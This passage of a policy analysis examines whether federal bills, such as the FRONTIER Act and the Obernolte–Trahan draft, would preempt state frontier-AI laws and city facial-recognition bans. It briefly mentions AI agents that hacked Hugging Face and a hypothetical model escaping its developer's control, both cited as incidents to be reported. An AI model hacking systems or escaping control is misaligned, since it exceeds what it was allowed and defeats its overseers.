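The order also asked the task force to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate that commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct such commerce even when Congress has passed no relevant law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

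The dormant Commerce Clause mainly prohibits protectionism by states. Courts almost always strike down a state law that favors local companies over out-of-state competitors. A law that treats them alike usually survives, but under a 1970 Supreme Court decision a judge may strike it down if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs. They estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2%. They argued for a broader rule that a state may not in practice control how businesses operate in other states, and did not claim that California was favoring its own farmers.

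All nine justices rejected a nearly automatic rule against state laws that affect what companies do elsewhere, since many ordinary state laws do. Some thought judges have no way to weigh a farmer's costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Others thought judges could, but disagreed about whether the farmers had alleged a large enough burden. The farmers lost 5 to 4, but a majority of the justices kept the test that balances a law's burdens against its benefits.

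State frontier AI laws look fairly safe by this standard. SB 53 doesn't favor Californian developers, and many of the companies it regulates are in California. A challenger would have to prove that disclosure and incident reporting impose a heavy burden on interstate commerce. Those duties probably cost a large developer well under 1% of its revenue. A state law that required approval before a developer could release a model anywhere in the country would be much easier to challenge.

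The dormant Commerce Clause is also of little use against bans on police facial recognition. It generally does not apply when a government acts as a customer and decides what to buy for itself. Portland's ban on private use does regulate businesses, but it applies equally to a local grocer and a national chain.

Congress can override all of these laws, even though the courts would otherwise uphold them, because it has power over interstate commerce. The Supreme Court does not let Congress simply forbid states to legislate, but that rule would not necessarily have invalidated the 2025 moratorium. In the decision that announced the rule, the Court approved the 1978 law that barred states from regulating airline prices, because that law gave airlines a federal right to operate free of such rules. Supporters of an AI moratorium could argue that it gives developers the same kind of right. A ban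 on a city's own use of a technology regulates no company, so it is hard to see what private right would justify voiding it.

### A "minimally burdensome" standard

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state safety and discrimination rules. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the proposal, and that it conflicted with laws in both Democratic and Republican states. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

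The framework is a set of recommendations and overrides no state or local law unless Congress acts on it. Its effect on a city's ban on police use of facial recognition would depend on the wording of the federal law, especially whether Congress kept the exemption for governments' own use of AI.

### Three years without state rules on development

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. The draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would bar states and cities from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The restriction would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

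Under the draft, development means what a developer does with a model before making it available to others, including training, fine-tuning and testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their general laws and their power over anything that happens at or after release, including how people use products built on the model.

The draft would permit facial recognition bans. The software contains an AI model under the draft's broad definition, but San Francisco and Portland restrict its use after someone else has developed and sold it. The only clause in doubt is Minneapolis's ban on contracts that would help another party develop or improve the technology. A court would probably leave that clause in place because it restricts the city's contracts, not the developer.

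State laws on frontier models would fare worse. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The text gives states a partial defense, since developers report many incidents after they release a model. But the safety frameworks mostly concern testing and precautions before release, which the draft counts as development. Most rules for models that a company never releases would also concern development.

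The draft also leaves a gap that a state might exploit. The state could no longer order developers to test their models, but it could try to ban anyone from offering untested models to its residents. This would formally be a rule about distribution, which the draft lets states regulate. California did something similar when it stopped nuclear construction on economic grounds after losing the power to regulate nuclear safety.

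In exchange, the draft would create federal duties for companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. Licensed private organizations would audit the large companies among them and judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could help enforce the audit rules. But the audits, like the preemption, would lapse after three years, and Congress could renew only the preemption.

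### The FRONTIER Act

DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Trahan cited an "urgent need" for federal rules on frontier AI and said she was open to revisions. In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

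This bill would preempt state requirements that AI developers make disclosures about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits of how they manage that risk, and report incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The bill's preemption has no expiry date, unlike the June draft's.

A city's facial recognition ban would easily survive the bill because it prohibits police or shops from using a product and imposes none of the three kinds of duty on a developer. The bill also expressly preserves state and local rules for people and companies that use AI, and rules for state governments' own use. It does not mention city governments' own use, but a ban outside the three areas doesn't need an exception.

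The federal rules would be stricter than California's in several ways. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets companies decide how much to promise. Loss of control over a frontier model would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. This rule would probably have covered the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, if their model was above the computation threshold.

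The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require new findings. An order would normally also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's answers. No state frontier law gives officials a comparable emergency power.

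The text has several weaknesses:

- The preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would get at least a year to publish frameworks and complete their first audits. California might therefore be unable to enforce its framework rules before the federal ones began.
- The under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, although most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models already fell below it.
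- The ban on state incident reporting covers incidents involving any AI model, not only frontier models. If a model below the threshold escaped its developer's control, federal law would not require a report and a state could not require one either.
- States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but the bill does not define "new". California could argue that duties it imposed in 2025 are not new, although the sponsors clearly intended to displace them.

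The three areas also leave out some of the strongest rules a state could pass, such as the emergency shutdown power that California officials proposed in November. The bill would not expressly prohibit a shutdown order, because it is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Oddly, California might be able to turn off a developer's model even though it could not ask the developer for a report. Developers would argue that such an order obstructs the federal scheme, and a court might agree.

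Senate negotiators have considered a broader bill. A September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether the bill would void a facial recognition ban depends on how the final text defines state AI laws.

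| Proposal | State rules displaced | Federal replacement | City ban on police use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws | None | In doubt | Struck out, 99–1 |
| Defense bill, 2025 | No settled text | No settled text | Unknown | Dropped |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None by itself | None | Stands | No ruling on its main theories |
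| White House framework, March 2026 | State safety and discrimination rules | "Minimally burdensome" standard | Probably stands | Recommendation only |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Rules on model development, for three years | Disclosure and audits | Stands | Sponsors moved to a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three kinds of duty for developers | Stricter duties and emergency orders | Stands | Not passed, under revision |
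| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care, power to block models | Depends on definitions | Not passed |

### The case for a national rule

Supporters of preemption worry that state laws will impose conflicting duties. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act promise a uniform standard that prevents "a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). This argument is weak for the three existing frontier laws, since a developer can follow the strictest version of each duty. It gets stronger as more states act, because the number of pairs of laws that could conflict rises from three with three laws to 190 with twenty. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of a real conflict (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be about 3% with three laws and 85% with twenty.

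Opponents can reply that the chances are not independent, because states copy each other's texts, as New York did with much of California's. They can also point out that most of the duties in these laws fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers.

A second complaint is that one state ends up governing the whole country. A developer normally sells the same model everywhere, so California's legislators can affect what Texans get even though Texans cannot vote for them. The usual reply is that a company chooses to do business in California and can build a separate product for it, as the pork producers could. This is less convincing for frontier models, since training a second one could be extremely expensive. The complaint matters less for disclosure rules, because Texans lose little when a developer publishes its safety framework.

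Federal expertise is probably the strongest argument for preemption. The June draft would have a federal center evaluate American and foreign models and work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A state official without a security clearance can't judge whether a model reveals something secret about biological weapons. This is a reason to have a federal regulator, but Congress could create one without voiding state rules. Cambridge had no experts to match those at NIH, so it wrote NIH's guidelines into its ordinance.

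The executive order also cites competition with China. In it, Trump argued that American companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation to win the AI race, and that state laws get in the way. If a few months' lead had great military value, even a modest delay might be too harmful. The strength of this argument depends on how long a rule delays a model. California's SB 53 requires paperwork but doesn't make developers wait for approval, whereas the emergency powers in the federal FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model for months. Anyone who mainly fears delay therefore has more reason to worry about the federal bill.

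### The case for leaving the states alone

Opponents of preemption point to Congress's failure to act on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that states are a backstop while Congress stalls. If Congress preempted state laws and then failed to update its own, nobody else could act.

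Supporters of a federal deal reply, with good reason, that state laws may make the deal possible. Developers want relief from those laws, so a member of Congress who wants audits can offer them preemption in return. On this view, refusing all preemption could mean getting no federal safety law. This is a reason to bargain hard, but the 2025 moratorium would have given developers what they wanted without requiring anything in return.

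Opponents also describe state laws as the only working safeguard. Congress has indeed passed no comparable law, but the state laws work less well than this description suggests. California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack, while the FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident probably would have. A national law with better definitions could improve safety even if it voided California's. The case for a moratorium that puts nothing in place of the state rules is much weaker.

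Carson also objected that the June draft would turn the states' minimum requirements into a federal maximum. The states wrote their laws as a first step and expected to strengthen them. A federal law that copied those modest duties and prohibited stronger ones would freeze policy at an early stage, when legislators knew least about the technology. The freeze would last three years. METR's measurements of how quickly AI is improving suggest that this is a long time for frontier models, though the draft's sponsors could call it short, and California found gaps in its law and proposed to fix them within one year.

 

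Trahan has since moved toward the opponents on this point. In a new summary on November 19, she called for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective, and the answer is not obvious. SB 53 sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that put lives at risk, but it defines incidents more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act. A court might compare the laws clause by clause, keeping the stricter deadline and discarding the narrower definition, or it might compare them as a whole and discard the entire state law. A floor would also give developers much less of the uniformity that was their main reason for accepting federal audits.

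### Central rules for development, state rules for use

The middle position is to regulate the development of models nationally and leave their uses to the states. This division fits the industry fairly well, because a developer builds one model for the whole country, while a police department or landlord uses it in one place. Local governments could still ban facial recognition, but the federal government would decide whether a dangerous frontier model could be developed.

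LawAI, a legal research institute, takes a version of this position. It called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but recommended against passing it as written. It would support a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act made changes of both kinds a month later.

The line between development and use is hard to draw. Under the June draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model is a developer of the new version. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records would therefore be a developer, and a state rule aimed specifically at that step could be void even though its purpose was to regulate medicine. Conversely, a developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research seems to be engaged in use, but the danger may reach far beyond the state, and a state that regulated it would have to inspect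 the company's research.

Supporters and opponents of preemption both object to the compromise. A company that wants one set of rules for hiring software would gain little, since states could still regulate how employers use it. People who distrust Congress would give up state control over the models that worry them most. The compromise's safety, and therefore its merit, depends on whether Congress writes strong rules for AI development and keeps them current.

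### What voters want

In a survey from early 2026 by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans thought the government had not regulated AI enough (cited in Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

These figures are evidence against a moratorium with no replacement, but they don't show which level of government people want to act. People who want a strict national law that overrides the states and people who want Congress to leave California alone could both agree that the government has done too little. The majority among Republicans, 53%, is also narrow. If a survey sampled 1,000 people and a third were Republicans, the margin of error for Republicans would be about 5 points either way, so the true share might not be a majority.

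A pollster would have to describe the federal replacement to learn what voters think of preemption. A poll about the June draft could ask "Should Congress stop states from regulating AI?" or "Should one national safety law replace different state laws?", and the two questions would probably get very different answers.

### After the midterms

Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January. Smith predicts that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Bills that haven't passed expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

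The new majority makes another bare moratorium very unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee a federal floor. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as skeptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need some Republican support to get a bill to the president.

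A compromise would probably have to combine duties strict enough for Democrats with enough preemption for the White House. If the two sides can't agree, the state laws will stay in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets, so developers will have to start complying with it even if Congress later replaces it.
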